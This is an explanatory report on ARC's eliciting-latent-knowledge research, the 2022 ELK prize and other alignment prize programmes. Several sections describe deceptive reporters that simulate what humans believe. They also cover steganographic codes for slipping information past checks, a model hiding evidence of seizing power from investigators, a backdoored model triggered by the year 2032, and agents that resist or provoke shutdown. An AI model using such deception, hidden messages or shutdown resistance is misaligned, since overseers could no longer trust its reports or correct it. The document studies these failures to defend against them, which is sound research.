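ARC's builder had already tried this with *regularizers*, which are penalties based on how a reporter works. Training then minimises the sum of two terms:

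total score = errors on the training questions + penalty

The direct translator and the human simulator make equally few errors, so training will produce whichever has the smaller penalty. The builder needs a penalty that is always larger for the human simulator.

The first candidate was to penalize complexity in training. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how a person thinks, while the direct translator only needs to know where each human concept appears in the predictor. If describing the human model takes 1,000 pages and describing the translator for a small predictor takes 10, the penalty would favor the translator. But the breaker can choose a bigger predictor. The translator's description may then grow, perhaps to 2,000 pages, while the description of the human stays the same length, in which case the penalty would favor the human simulator.

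Penalizing computing time looked more promising. The human simulator has to run inference through the entire human model to answer even one question, while the direct translator can look up a result that the predictor has already computed. This advantage might last as both the predictor and the problems grow. The breaker answered that the training questions might need only easy inference. The simulator would then need a fixed amount of computation, and with a large enough predictor, the translator would again need more. Very hard questions don't necessarily help, because neither reporter could answer some of them, such as what an encrypted message says. ARC could not rule out a set of questions of the right difficulty, and thought this counterexample left much more hope than the earlier ones.

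The builder next penalised reporters for reading results that the predictor computes late. If the predictor simulates events in order, it represents a theft as soon as the theft happens in the simulation. The direct translator can answer at that point, but the human simulator needs the full video, since a clue might appear at the end, such as a tear in a fake screen in front of the camera.

The breaker imagined a robber who tampers with the camera, then steals the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once he has tampered with the camera, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is not yet certain that he will steal it. A bad reporter can stop as soon as it finds either that the diamond will be safe or that people will think so. It can therefore answer earlier than the honest reporter, so the penalty favours the bad reporter.

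The builder then proposed a new penalty that rose with the logarithm of the number of predictors a reporter worked with. The human simulator needs only the actions and the video, so it works with many predictors. The direct translator is specific to its predictor, as a dictionary is to its language. For example, it might check whether nodes 38 and 187 of the predictor are equal, which would produce nonsense with a predictor whose nodes meant something else.

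A bad reporter can escape this penalty by memorising its own predictor and giving nonsense answers for any other. A complicated predictor would be hard to memorise, but some enormous predictors are simple to describe. For example, a few laws may govern a vast number of atoms in a simulation of physics. Such a predictor is easy to memorise and may be hard to translate, so the same example can defeat the penalties for complexity, computing time and working with many predictors.

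At the start, almost any predictor gave the breaker a counterexample, but by this stage the breaker needed a much more unusual case. ARC thought that penalizing reporters for working with many predictors was promising in what seemed to be the typical case, where the reporter is much simpler than the predictor.

The report's last idea was to compare a reporter's answers across situations. If two plans lead to almost identical events but people can see the tampering in only one, a reporter that mentions tampering only in that one is probably simulating people. Checks like this would force a bad reporter to keep its answers consistent across a huge number of possible comparisons, and answering truthfully might be less work.

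The breaker replied that a bad reporter could also simulate the checks and give whatever answers would look consistent to the people applying them. The effort this takes might depend mainly on the human's model, so it would not necessarily grow with the predictor. ARC called this argument "very far from watertight".

ARC ended the report without a strategy that had survived, but was still hopeful. It had first thought the core difficulty was finding any training objective that favoured the direct translator. Several penalties now seemed to do this in the simplest cases, and ARC was no longer sure there was a fundamental difficulty at all.

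### The case against the worst-case standard

Under the worst-case standard, a strategy that produced an honest reporter in 99% of plausible situations would fail, and so would one that did so in 1%. A participant in the later ELK contest run by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) objected to this in a review posted under ARC's announcement of the report. The participant preferred to rank proposals by how much they reduce the chance of misalignment, and asked what might make ARC change its approach, such as very powerful AI being two years away while ARC still had no worst-case solution.

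ARC acknowledges on its home page that its method may completely miss strategies that exploit the structure of realistic models. But the method lets researchers consider many ideas quickly and rule out most of them without building anything. Christiano and colleagues expected a practical attempt at ELK to combine many of the ideas that had failed, and they expected developers to learn from the counterexamples which failures to watch for. Rejection in the game therefore means only that a strategy isn't a complete solution.

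The search also depends on what the players can imagine. ARC said it wanted a strategy for which it could think of no counterexample despite trying hard. If the breaker overlooks a counterexample, a flawed strategy survives, although later experiments might expose it. An idea that the builder overlooks is harder to notice, because failing to think of a solution looks the same as there being none. The nine strategies did not cover even all the readily available ideas. Before opening its contest to outsiders, ARC published counterexamples to further approaches based on suggestions from four other people.

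Adding players to the game helps only if they think differently from the first ones. The contest participant recalled that in early 2022 people held weekend retreats about ELK and exchanged training strategies over lunch and dinner. The participant said this shared culture had helped them learn about alignment, but was sympathetic to the argument that it had also reduced independent thinking.

### ARC's work after the report

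In December 2021 Christiano and colleagues hoped that by the end of 2022 they would be much closer to solving ELK, or at least to understanding what made it so difficult. Christiano thought there was about a 50% chance that ELK could be solved in the worst case, and a 25% chance that major progress within a year would change their picture of the problem.

No solution followed, and ARC turned to *heuristic arguments*, which estimate a calculation's output by analysing its parts. These arguments treat quantities as unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise. ARC released a paper on how to formalise this presumption of independence, and described the question as central to its approach to ELK.

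An explanation might make the SmartVault's reporter unnecessary. Normally the predictor predicts that the camera will show a diamond because there is a diamond in the room. A program that could identify that reason might raise an alarm when the same prediction arose for another reason, such as a hacked camera. ARC calls this *mechanistic anomaly detection*. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 personal account by an ARC researcher, nobody has yet turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and it is mostly on hold.

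In 2025 ARC adopted a more concrete goal, which *Competing with sampling* explains. The usual way to estimate how often a network does something is to run it on many random inputs, but this is impractical for very rare behaviour. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If we can tell from the network's structure that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is about one in 10¹⁸. Estimating this by random testing would take roughly 10¹⁸ trials, but about three million are enough to estimate the probabilities of the three conditions separately.

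ARC conjectures that every kind of network has a method of this sort that does at least as well as random testing, if it is given a suitable explanation of the network. ARC calls this the *matching sampling principle*. The explanation may be as large as the network and as unreadable to people, since a program will use it. ARC expects such methods to do far better than random testing on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

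By 2026 ARC had an algorithm that beat random testing at estimating the average output of simple networks with random weights. Jacob Hilton's *Low probability estimation* (2025) also described ARC's experiments with small trained language models of one to four layers. Hilton gave the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032, so tests in earlier years could easily miss the deception.

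ARC's current plan responds to one of the breaker's moves in 2021, that science might fall behind gradient descent. ARC wants to build the explanation while the network trains, adding each new fact as the network learns it. If the network later planned something based on physics unknown to people, the estimate of catastrophic risk would already take that physics into account. ARC has also relaxed its limit on extra computation. The 2021 report allowed only a little, but *Competing with sampling* describes doubling the computation as a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

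The original problem remains, however. ARC's estimates need a program that decides which outputs count as catastrophic, and a sufficiently capable model might fool it. ARC mostly left this out of its 2025 account. Christiano returned as ARC's executive director in 2026, and he described the same gap in the discussion of his post *Returning to ARC*. Researchers could use an estimator to predict how likely an investigation is to find that something has gone horribly wrong, and the estimate should jump when a model starts trying to seize power. But it might not jump if the model could hide the evidence from any investigation. To cover that case, researchers would have to refer to the causes of what people observe and not only to the observations, as they would with the fake diamond.

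Christiano thinks ARC has about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. The plan assumes that everything a network does has a good explanation, which he considers very likely, and that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, which he considers less likely than not. ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest networks it studies. If the approach won't work, he thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

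The hope for 2022 was therefore at best half met. The search did not produce a solution, and more than four years passed before Friedl and colleagues gave the clearest proof of why one part of the problem is hard. But ARC learned enough to replace its question with a more basic one, and it still refers readers to the 2021 report for its wider agenda and methods.

### Experiments on latent knowledge

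Other researchers have studied ELK in real models, using a looser standard than ARC's. Their results suggest that models often contain knowledge that doesn't appear in their answers. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites findings that models can estimate whether their own answers are correct, and that simple patterns in their internal activity track whether statements are true, even when nobody has labelled the true ones. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, builds on one method for finding such patterns in its *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* project.

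The most direct imitation of the SmartVault uses "quirky" models. Researchers fine-tuned language models to make systematic mistakes when the name "Bob" appeared in the question, and to answer correctly otherwise. They then trained a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity, using only questions without Bob. The probe could recover the correct answer on questions with Bob, even though the model answered them wrongly. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) describes this result and repeats the experiment on other types of network.

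This is encouraging because the probe learned from easy cases and worked on cases where the model's answers were false. But the researchers had built the mistakes into a model that already represented the right answers in terms people understand. The experiment did not include a predictor with an alien ontology, the case that defeated ARC's builder.

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a particular fact while denying that they knew it. One model, for instance, wrote replies that fitted a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. Many of the techniques they tried helped an AI auditor guess the secret better than simple baselines did. Again, the researchers could score the auditor because they knew the secret.

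Another line of work uses no human labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, presents an algorithm for drawing out a model's abilities. In tests of common misconceptions, mathematics and helpfulness, it worked about as well as training on human labels. Without labels to copy, a model is less likely to learn to predict what labellers would say, though it could still have learned what people would say from its original training text.

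Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that tests of these methods may have been too easy. In many of the test datasets, no feature is more prominent than the truth, so a method that finds the most prominent feature will seem to have found the truth. In real use, the most prominent feature might be something else, such as what people tend to believe. The team built datasets with three realistic difficulties and tried existing methods on them, including training on easy questions, which was ARC's starting point. They also tried averaging several models and combining training on easy questions with label-free training. These additions sometimes helped, but no technique they tested did reliably well on all three difficulties.

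## What 197 contest entries proposed: the ELK prize, 2022

ARC's report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) ended without a strategy that survived every counterexample. In January 2022, ARC offered prizes for better strategies. ARC was about a year old and had two researchers, Paul Christiano and Mark Xu, according to Holden Karnofsky's *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* (2022). Six weeks later, they had 197 proposals to compare with their own ideas.

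### The rules

Entrants played the builder and ARC played the breaker. Each entry had to describe a way to train the SmartVault's reporter that would favour the direct translator, which reports what the AI knows, over the human simulator, which reports what a person watching the video would believe.

The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered between $5,000 and $50,000. To win $5,000, an entry had to defeat every counterexample that ARC had already described, but it didn't have to solve ELK. ARC reserved the $50,000 prize for a proposal that it had not considered and that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break. Promising ideas that ARC had already considered and new counterexamples could earn amounts in between.

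The Alignment Research Center (ARC) summarised the existing counterexamples as nine features of a hard case, such as an enormous predictor with a short description. The list included counterexamples to ideas from four outsiders, who had made proposals before the contest and received $11,000 between them. ARC's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* explains that these early proposals relied on the hopes that extra sensors or experiments would expose tampering and that hidden tampering would resemble tampering people could see. Contest entries therefore had to work even if both hopes failed.

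The list could also grow during the contest. ARC reserved the right to publish any idea that several entries shared, along with a counterexample that later entries would have to defeat. But it seems to have held back most of this material. It asked entrants to keep their submissions private until the deadline and promised to release summaries and counterexamples afterwards. This kept the entries more independent, but it meant that many people could spend weeks on an idea ARC already knew how to break.

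ARC told entrants that it was most interested in penalties that depended on a model's internal structure, and that it would hold proposals based only on better data or on the model's behaviour to a higher standard. Entrants could email a rough outline and ask whether it was likely to qualify.

Finding new ideas was only one aim of the contest. Karnofsky, who sat on ARC's board, wrote that it existed mostly to find people ARC might hire. ARC itself wanted more people to understand the problem well enough to contribute, and was willing to pay for ideas it had already thought of.

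### Entries and prizes

By 14 January, 25 people had sent in 30 distinct proposals. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* announced $70,000 in awards, including $20,000 for Sam Marks. ARC counted eight winners, but its list names only seven. The eighth may be Karnofsky, whose proposals would have earned $15,000 if he had not been ineligible as a board member.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, published in March 2022, reports that 32 of the 197 proposals won prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and another 24 received honourable mentions worth $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won $50,000. ARC acknowledged that it had made many fuzzy judgement calls, applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and no doubt made mistakes that it didn't have time to correct.

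ARC sorted the winners by their central idea:

| Central idea | Winning entries listed |
|---|---|
| Train a reporter that is useful to another AI | 16 |
| Penalise a reporter for depending on too many parts of the predictor | 6 |
| Train a sequence of reporters for increasingly powerful predictors | 3 |
| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it | 2 |
| Require the reporter's answers to change smoothly | 1 |
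| Use the reporter to make changes inside the predictor | 1 |

These add up to 29 entries, three fewer than the number of prizes. Karnofsky appears in two families, while Scott Viteri, who won $10,000 in the first round, isn't listed in any. ARC also describes a seventh prize-winning strategy without naming its proposers, so the missing prizes may have gone to entries that used it.

### A reporter that another AI finds useful

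The largest family of proposals relies on the fact that only the direct translator gives different answers about two situations that look the same on video. Training could therefore reward a reporter whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state.

However, a bad reporter can vary its answers at random. It works out which possible worlds would fit the video, then picks one using the predictor's activations (the numbers its units compute) as a source of randomness. ARC had already listed this counterexample, so the best entries that relied on variation alone received honourable mentions.

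The winning entries rewarded useful information instead of mere variation. They added an auxiliary model, which receives the reporter's answers and uses them to do some task. In the most common version, the task is to guess the predictor's activations. Training could then minimise a sum such as:

total score = errors on the training questions + λ × the auxiliary model's errors

The number λ sets how much usefulness counts. The direct translator should score well, because its answers summarise what the predictor has computed. The human simulator's answers depend only on the video and the actions, so they leave out most of that information. Random answers contain some information about the activations that produced them, but recovering the activations might take a huge amount of computation. The strategy is therefore most plausible when the auxiliary model has limited computing power.

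In *ELK contest submission*, Krakovna, Varma and Kumar built this idea into the predictor, which has to forecast the video by querying the reporter. If the reporter only simulates a person, its answers leave out whatever people don't understand, so the forecasts should get worse in situations that require superhuman understanding. The reporter also trains on questions people have answered, which is meant to keep its language natural.

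ARC's first counterexample was *steganography*, which means hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one. The reporter could send information to the auxiliary model through its choice of words, since "the diamond is in the room" and "the room contains the diamond" mean the same thing to a person but could stand for different digits in a code. It could also encode information in answers that people can't check. Suppose it answers 100 independent yes-or-no questions, and the true answer to each is yes 90% of the time. Because most of the true answers are predictable, honest answers would carry only about 47 bits of information, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. A reporter that ignored the truth and used each answer as a digit could send 100 bits. Training the reporter for usefulness would then favour the code. ARC thought channels like these would essentially always be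 available, so it gave only an honourable mention to entries that they could break.

Many entrants tried to close these channels by removing variations in wording or allowing only a few possible answers to each question. They also required the answers to be consistent with each other, so that the reporter could not make up each one separately. Krakovna and colleagues proposed penalising long or unpredictable answers, as well as questions and answers that did not look human. They acknowledged that limiting the length of answers could make the system less competitive.

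The reporter could get past these defences by hiding its message in its choice of which imaginary world to describe. In effect, it would number the worlds that a person would consider consistent with the video, then describe the one whose number is the message. Its answers would be consistent because they would all describe the same world. ARC's simplest example is the dark side of the moon, since the reporter could say almost anything about it without contradicting itself. Avoiding irrelevant questions would fix that example. But whenever someone might have tampered with the camera, the video leaves many relevant facts open, including whether anyone did. The reporter might then answer that the camera is working because that answer helps encode the message.

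This harder counterexample assumes that the reporter can compute such a code efficiently, which may often be impossible. ARC considered this a substantial extra assumption, so it awarded prizes to the entries that forced it to make one. In the discussion of their post, Krakovna and colleagues agreed that penalizing unpredictable answers would not stop steganography in general.

A winner's follow-up, *Note-Taking without Hidden Messages*, proposes training two networks that describe their internal states in words. Each would probably develop a different code, so training one to write notes similar to the other's should favour language that people understand. The networks could still develop a shared code, though this might be harder than developing separate ones.

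### A sequence of reporters

Three winning entries tried to fix ARC's complexity penalty, which had failed because a large enough predictor could make the direct translator more complicated than the human simulator. The entrants proposed training a series of gradually more powerful predictors, M₁ to M_N, with a reporter for each, R₁ to R_N. Training would penalise the difference between each reporter and the next, rather than the complexity of the final one.

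Suppose the human simulator takes 1,000 pages to describe. The translator for the first predictor takes 10 pages, and each later predictor requires another 20. After 100 further predictors, the translator takes 2,010 pages, so a penalty on total length would favour the human simulator. But at each step, updating the translator adds only 20 pages, while switching to the human simulator would add about 1,000, so training keeps the translator. ARC noted that many machine learning researchers similarly hope that a model trained to be honest early on will stay honest, because staying honest takes only small updates.

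The argument fails if a predictor adopts a fundamentally different way of predicting the world. ARC's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. A predictor could calculate every cell or track "gliders", small patterns that move across the grid, and there may be no useful intermediate method.

A predictor could still introduce the second method gradually, for instance by averaging 99% of the old prediction with 1% of the new one. Its predictions would barely change, but an honest reporter would need a complete translator for the new method. If that translator took 1,500 pages, adding the human simulator would be simpler. The reporter would then translate anything represented in the old way and simulate a person for the rest. As the predictor relied more on the new method, the reporter would become less honest.

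A builder could object that a predictor using both methods might learn to translate between them. For example, it might track gliders across most of the grid but calculate every cell in an important region. The honest reporter could then reuse this translator. ARC replied that the predictor might improve more by refining the new method than by learning to translate. This possibility defeats the strategy under the worst-case standard, but it does not show how often real networks would develop this way.

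### How ARC broke the other winning entries

The six entries in the second-largest family built on ARC's earlier penalty for reading results that the predictor computes late. The entrants looked for other ways to use the fact that the two reporters need different parts of the predictor, and each had a weakness:

- **The reporter chooses which activations to read and pays for each one.** It may need fewer activations to find out what people will believe than to find out what is true.
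- **The reporter can read only a fixed set of activations for each question.** The predictor might store facts in unpredictable places, like sentences added to a list in the order it noticed them, so an honest reporter might not find the answer.
- **The reporter sees a random selection of activations.** If the human simulator needs far fewer of them, almost any selection that is sufficient for an honest answer also lets the reporter simulate a person.

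ARC was unsure whether the first of these weaknesses counted as a new counterexample, because it had the same structure as one in the report. Most of the entries had other parts that took more work to break.

Marks's $20,000 proposal was the only winner based on continuity. In its example, a thief commits a series of robberies, each time putting a screen showing a false picture in front of the camera. The screen takes one second to go up in the first robbery and half as long in each one after that. By the tenth, it goes up in about two milliseconds, between two frames of the video. The ninth and tenth robberies are nearly identical, so the direct translator gives almost the same answer for both. The human simulator changes its answer, because a person can no longer see the trick. Training could therefore penalise a reporter for giving very different answers when the predictor's activations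 are very similar.

This works only if similar activations represent similar events. A predictor might describe the world in sentences, where adding "not" is a tiny change that reverses the meaning. ARC considered forcing the predictor to use a smoother representation, but small physical differences can also have large effects. For example, a slight change in a ball's momentum can put it somewhere quite different a few seconds later. ARC had not found a definition of continuity that reliably favoured the direct translator.

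The two compression entries would have another model shorten the predictor's state before it reached the reporter. The result should contain enough information to answer questions about the world but not enough to reconstruct the video. ARC's counterexample was a compressor that predicts which worlds a person would consider likely and gives those worlds the shortest codes. It could be very efficient because it discards everything that means nothing to people. The simplest version has to list every possible world, though, and ARC was not sure that a practical version existed. ARC thought compression did make a bad reporter's task harder.

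Abram Demski's entry used *causal interventions*, changing one thing to see what follows. People ask what would have happened if the answer to some question had been different. The system makes the smallest change to the predictor's state that produces the new answer, reruns the later calculations, and runs the reporter on more questions. People then judge whether the answers make sense together. A bad reporter could pass by monitoring one spot in the predictor. It normally simulates a person, but if that spot has changed, it decodes the change as a description of the hypothetical situation and simulates a person who has been told about it. Changing that spot is then the smallest change available, so the system selects it, and the answers make sense.

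In the strategy with no named entrant, the predictor could hand some of its work to another AI that reasons in human terms. It would seemingly have to describe the situation honestly to get useful help, but it could instead make up a story about a room with a computer running whatever calculation the predictor needed. If later events in the story depended on the computer's output, the other AI would have to do the calculation to continue the story.

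### Evidence of convergence

Before the contest, ARC wrote that it had explored only a small fraction of a large space of possible training strategies. Afterwards, it reported that most submissions used approaches it had also considered, and that it had underestimated how much the proposals would converge. The families of proposals in its results, including those that won nothing, covered about 90% of the submissions.

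The winners were also concentrated in a few families. Of the 29 listed entries, 16 (55%) belonged to the largest family and 22 (76%) to the largest two. Marks and Demski each had a family to themselves. These counts can be used to estimate how many families the contest missed, but they cover only the winners. ARC did not publish how many losing entries each family had, and an idea that many people submitted could be missing from the list because ARC already had a counterexample to it.

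The entries may have converged because there are few possible approaches to ELK, or because there are many but only a few are easy to find. The concentration of entries is consistent with both explanations. Most entrants had six weeks at most, and many were new to the subject, so they would probably have found the easy ideas first in either case.

The entrants also started from the same text. ARC's report introduced the problem through examples of moves by the builder and breaker, and Karnofsky recommended the contest partly because these examples made it easier to continue the game. At least six winning entries extended a strategy from the report. Ideas also spread in conversations and online comments. David Dalrymple, who won a retroactive prize, estimated in the discussion of the first-round results that he would have been only half as likely to have his idea if he hadn't read an earlier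 comment by Viteri. He suggested giving Viteri 25% of his prize, based on the Shapley value. By his estimate, half the idea's value depended on both of them, so they would share that half equally.

But the shared text cannot easily explain all of the overlap with ARC. A winning entry had to survive every published counterexample, so entrants could not win by just copying a strategy from the report. ARC also had unpublished ideas, and it found that most entrants had arrived at approaches it had already considered. This suggests that people who understand the problem in ARC's terms tend to take the same next steps.

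The rules probably made those steps more similar. ARC discouraged entries based on better data and asked for penalties on the model's structure, and its requirement that solutions be competitive excluded most changes to the predictor. One participant suggested rewarding the AI for using concepts that people could recognise inside its network. In the discussion of the contest rules, people who had co-written the ELK report replied that restricting an AI to human concepts might make its predictions worse. The idea might work in practice if the loss were small and developers accepted it, but ARC was not looking for that kind of solution. The prizes for known ideas also gave entrants less reason to avoid obvious ones.

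How much the entries converged depends on how the judges grouped them. ARC grouped them by counterexample, so the largest family includes auxiliary models that guess activations, forecast future observations and defend sensors. An engineer might consider these separate methods. But ARC also describes compression as similar to using fewer activations, and combining those two families would leave five instead of six.

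ARC's results do not distinguish between these explanations, but the shared text and the rules are enough to explain much of the pattern. The contest is therefore weak evidence that the space of ELK strategies is small, and much weaker evidence about the space of alignment approaches. A better test would give one group ARC's report and another only a plain statement of the problem, then compare their proposals.

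### What ARC learned from outsiders

ARC wrote that several submissions contained perspectives, tricks or counterexamples that it had not seen before, but did not list them. Prize size is only a rough guide to novelty, because ARC also paid for promise and clarity. Even Marks's proposal had some precedent, since ARC noted that an earlier paper had discussed a similar intuition.

The contest also tested the counterexamples ARC had published as the breaker. Under the rules, each prize went to an entry that those counterexamples did not defeat, though this is less certain for the entries that depended on fewer activations. The list was therefore incomplete in at least several ways. ARC found a response to every winning strategy, but some responses required more pessimistic assumptions than before, such as that there is an efficient way to hide messages in imaginary worlds.

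Two researchers working together could have produced most of the same families of proposals, and apparently they had. But they couldn't have learned on their own how often other people would think of each one. Their list would have included continuity and usefulness to another AI as one idea each, but usefulness to another AI was far more common among winning entries. Another contest with the same instructions would probably produce many more versions of the usefulness idea. To find something different, ARC would have to change the instructions or the entrants.

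After the contest, a member of ARC wrote that about nine months of work had mostly ruled out a simple trick for solving ELK but had not revealed a fundamental obstacle. They put the chance of a complete worst-case solution at perhaps one in three.

ARC did not publish all the entries, though it encouraged people to post their own. About 20 of the 197 fell outside the families ARC described, and in its results ARC did not explain what these entries proposed or why they failed. They are the entries most likely to contain unusual ideas, as well as misunderstandings of the problem.

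## Other prizes, funding calls and programmes that sought new approaches

ARC gave its contestants one task and a list of counterexamples to overcome. Other organisers have asked for new alignment ideas with fewer restrictions. The table compares three of their calls, which range from a prize for work on any topic to an international fund with a published research agenda.

| Call | What people had to address | Entries | Awards | Money |
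|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, 2017–2018 | Anything that advances the understanding of alignment | About 99, over four rounds | 17 | $60,000 |
| Alignment Awards, 2022–2023 | Goal misgeneralization or the shutdown problem | 118 | 7, plus honourable mentions | $61,000, plus $1,000 per mention |
| Alignment Project, 2025–2026 | Stopping AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions, or designing systems that don't attempt them | More than 800 | 60 | £27 million |

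### The AI Alignment Prize

In November 2017, Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2017) offered $5,000, funded by Christiano, for publicly posted work on alignment. Authors could choose any topic as long as they first published the work during the contest. The organisers were so pleased with the entries that they awarded $15,000 and announced another round.

The number of entries fell from 40 in the first round to 37, 12 and 10 in the next three, according to *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*, a page on LessWrong, the forum that hosted the contest. In the third round Mowshowitz and Slepnev gave the top prize to Vanessa Kosoy for an essay on a research agenda that applies the mathematics of learning to alignment. They ended the prize after the fourth round, as they explain in *Announcement AI alignment prize round 4 winners* (2019). One organiser thought that offering ten times the money would mostly attract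 bad entries, and had no better idea for making the contest grow.

Two entries shared first place in the last round. Alexander Turner, a former intern at the research centre CHAI (2019), proposed attainable utility preservation, which penalises an AI for changing its ability to achieve a range of other goals. The other winner, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency*, is about agents that are part of the environment they act in. It describes problems more than a method for solving them, which the open rules allowed.

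Commenters disagreed about whether the prize had produced any new work. One complained that most winners would have done the same research anyway. Another found no winner who worked full-time on something other than alignment, but Turner replied that he had developed an earlier winning idea in his spare time, alongside coursework and research on designing molecules. Kosoy thought she would probably not have written her essay without the prize, or would have written it much later, because she was reluctant to publish anything without substantial theorems. A reader of the first results, published in *Announcement AI alignment prize winners and next round*, said the prize had prompted them to put real effort into alignment, though not because of the money.

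The same argument had come up in an earlier round, when a 67-page paper that was already in progress won a prize. Defenders of the award replied that organisers should pay for good output, and that if they paid only for work that would not otherwise exist, every winner would have to make up a story about how much the prize had motivated them. Getting existing ideas written down is itself useful to a search, because other people can then criticise them.

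At least one winning entry to an open call later became the subject of a narrower contest. In 2023 the research organisation ALTER offered $50,000 for the best contribution to Kosoy's agenda, with a list of eligible topics and the possibility of a research job. The question behind *Embedded Agency* also appears in UK AISI's 2025 agenda.

### The Alignment Awards

The Alignment Awards offered prizes for work on two problems, goal misgeneralization and the shutdown problem, and the organisers aimed mainly at people who had never worked on alignment. Goal misgeneralization is the inner alignment failure seen in CoinRun, where a skilled agent pursued the wrong goal. The shutdown problem is how to design a capable AI that lets people turn it off. According to *Announcing AI Alignment Awards* (2022), entrants had up to 500 words and could define a problem better, find new examples or identify new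 difficulties instead of proposing a solution. The organisers advertised prizes of up to $100,000 but expected most to be between $1,000 and $20,000.

*Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* (2023) summarises the entry that won the largest prize, $16,000, by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. An agent that expects to achieve more by staying on has a reason to stop people from pressing its shutdown button. Rewarding it for being shut down may give it a reason to get the button pressed. Thornley proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, more useful agents will try to prevent or cause the button press in more situations. A safe and useful agent therefore has to violate one of the assumptions, so he examined which one designers could most sensibly give up.

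Thornley chose completeness, the assumption that an agent always either prefers one of two options or is exactly indifferent between them. People often violate it. Someone may have no preference between becoming a teacher and becoming a lawyer, and still have none if the teaching job pays £100 more. If they had been exactly indifferent, they would now prefer teaching. Thornley calls this lack of preference a preferential gap, and wants agents to have one between any two courses of events in which the button is pressed at different times. Such an agent would have no reason to give up anything to delay or hasten the press. To train it, developers would put it in the same situation repeatedly and reward it for choosing each possible timing equally often.

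Thornley called the training method speculative, and worried that an agent might lose its preferential gaps as it became more capable. His theorems have held up. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) analyses a 2024 version of them that has six assumptions, including that preferences don't form a cycle and that agents plan by reasoning backwards from the end. If all six hold, an agent that thinks it can do more good by staying on will prevent its own shutdown.

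Maximilian Snyder won $11,000 for proving that two attractive rules for such an agent conflict. Under one rule, if two actions make shutdown equally likely, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected value. Under the other, if an action gives a better result both when shutdown happens and when it doesn't, the agent prefers that action, even if it changes the chance of shutdown. Snyder's proof uses a choice between four actions. The numbers here are an illustration of how it works:

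| Action | Chance of shutdown | Value if shut down | Value if not | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| B | 90% | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| C | 10% | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| D | 10% | 11 | 1 | 2 |

The expected-value rule makes the agent prefer A to B and C to D. But B beats C and D beats A whether or not shutdown happens, so the other rule makes it prefer B to C and D to A. The agent therefore prefers A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A, so whichever action it picks, it prefers another. Nate Soares, one of the judges, expected the result to be useful for examining proposals, because anyone making one has to give up one of the rules and justify doing so.

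Only three of the seven winning entries proposed a way to build or train an agent. One was Thornley's. Elliot Nelson's would make shutdown attractive to an agent that is unsure of its objective, because people could correct its beliefs and restart it. Pedro Afonso Oitavén de Sousa's would train an agent together with a simplified explanation of why it will behave well. The other four were Snyder's theorem, a framework for predicting which goals training produces, a theory of how human values are structured, and a way of getting language models to write tests for other models. John Wentworth, another judge, wrote that the framework was not a particularly promising proposal but showed an unusually strong grasp of the problem.

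A narrow call also commits the organisers to a view of which problems are open. One critic, who had published work on AI that accepts correction, thought the technical side of the shutdown problem was mostly solved and the hard part was getting companies to use the solutions. The critic also worried that two judges believed alignment needed a scientific revolution and so might undervalue less radical entries. Machine learning researchers objected that the panel had few publications in their field. The organisers answered that few people had thought hard about these two problems, and that they had chosen judges who had.

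### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) fund for alignment research is much larger than either prize, and it pays for proposed work. Its research agenda lists many specific questions, but AISI also invited proposals on anything that addressed its two main challenges. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI assessed them for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the strength of the team. It shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans, and funded 60 after expert review. The grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million.

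AISI describes some projects that an alignment contest might not have attracted. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how rules and incentives could guide AI systems, and whether designers could shape a system's behaviour by making it remember some things and forget others. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on a training algorithm whose results follow a known probability distribution, which might make it easier to steer a model towards safer solutions.

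Another grant supports Scientist AI, which Dung and Mai had thought better suited to public money than to companies. But Scientist AI is not a new idea, and AISI emphasises feasibility and strong teams, which probably favours approaches that someone has already developed.

In February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced the grants, which went to projects from only 8 countries. The government expected to open a second round that summer. AISI later said in *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

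### Refine

In 2022 Adam Shimi ran Refine, a three-month paid programme in London, hosted by the AI company Conjecture, for people who wanted to develop their own theoretical approaches to alignment. He was trying to produce new researchers rather than new proposals, and hoped to find more people like Christiano, Wentworth, Kosoy and Hubinger, each of whom had a distinct research agenda. In Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment*, he argued that newcomers wrongly believed they had to master mathematics, philosophy or machine learning first, and that those who started alone got almost no feedback.

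Five people took part. A few weeks after they finished, Shimi judged in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022) that none had met his target. Two were pursuing their own ideas, but these were not radically different from established approaches. One was still developing an idea, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one wanted to learn more before working on alignment directly. The participants had written about 25 posts, and all said they would highly recommend the programme. Shimi expected most to contribute eventually.

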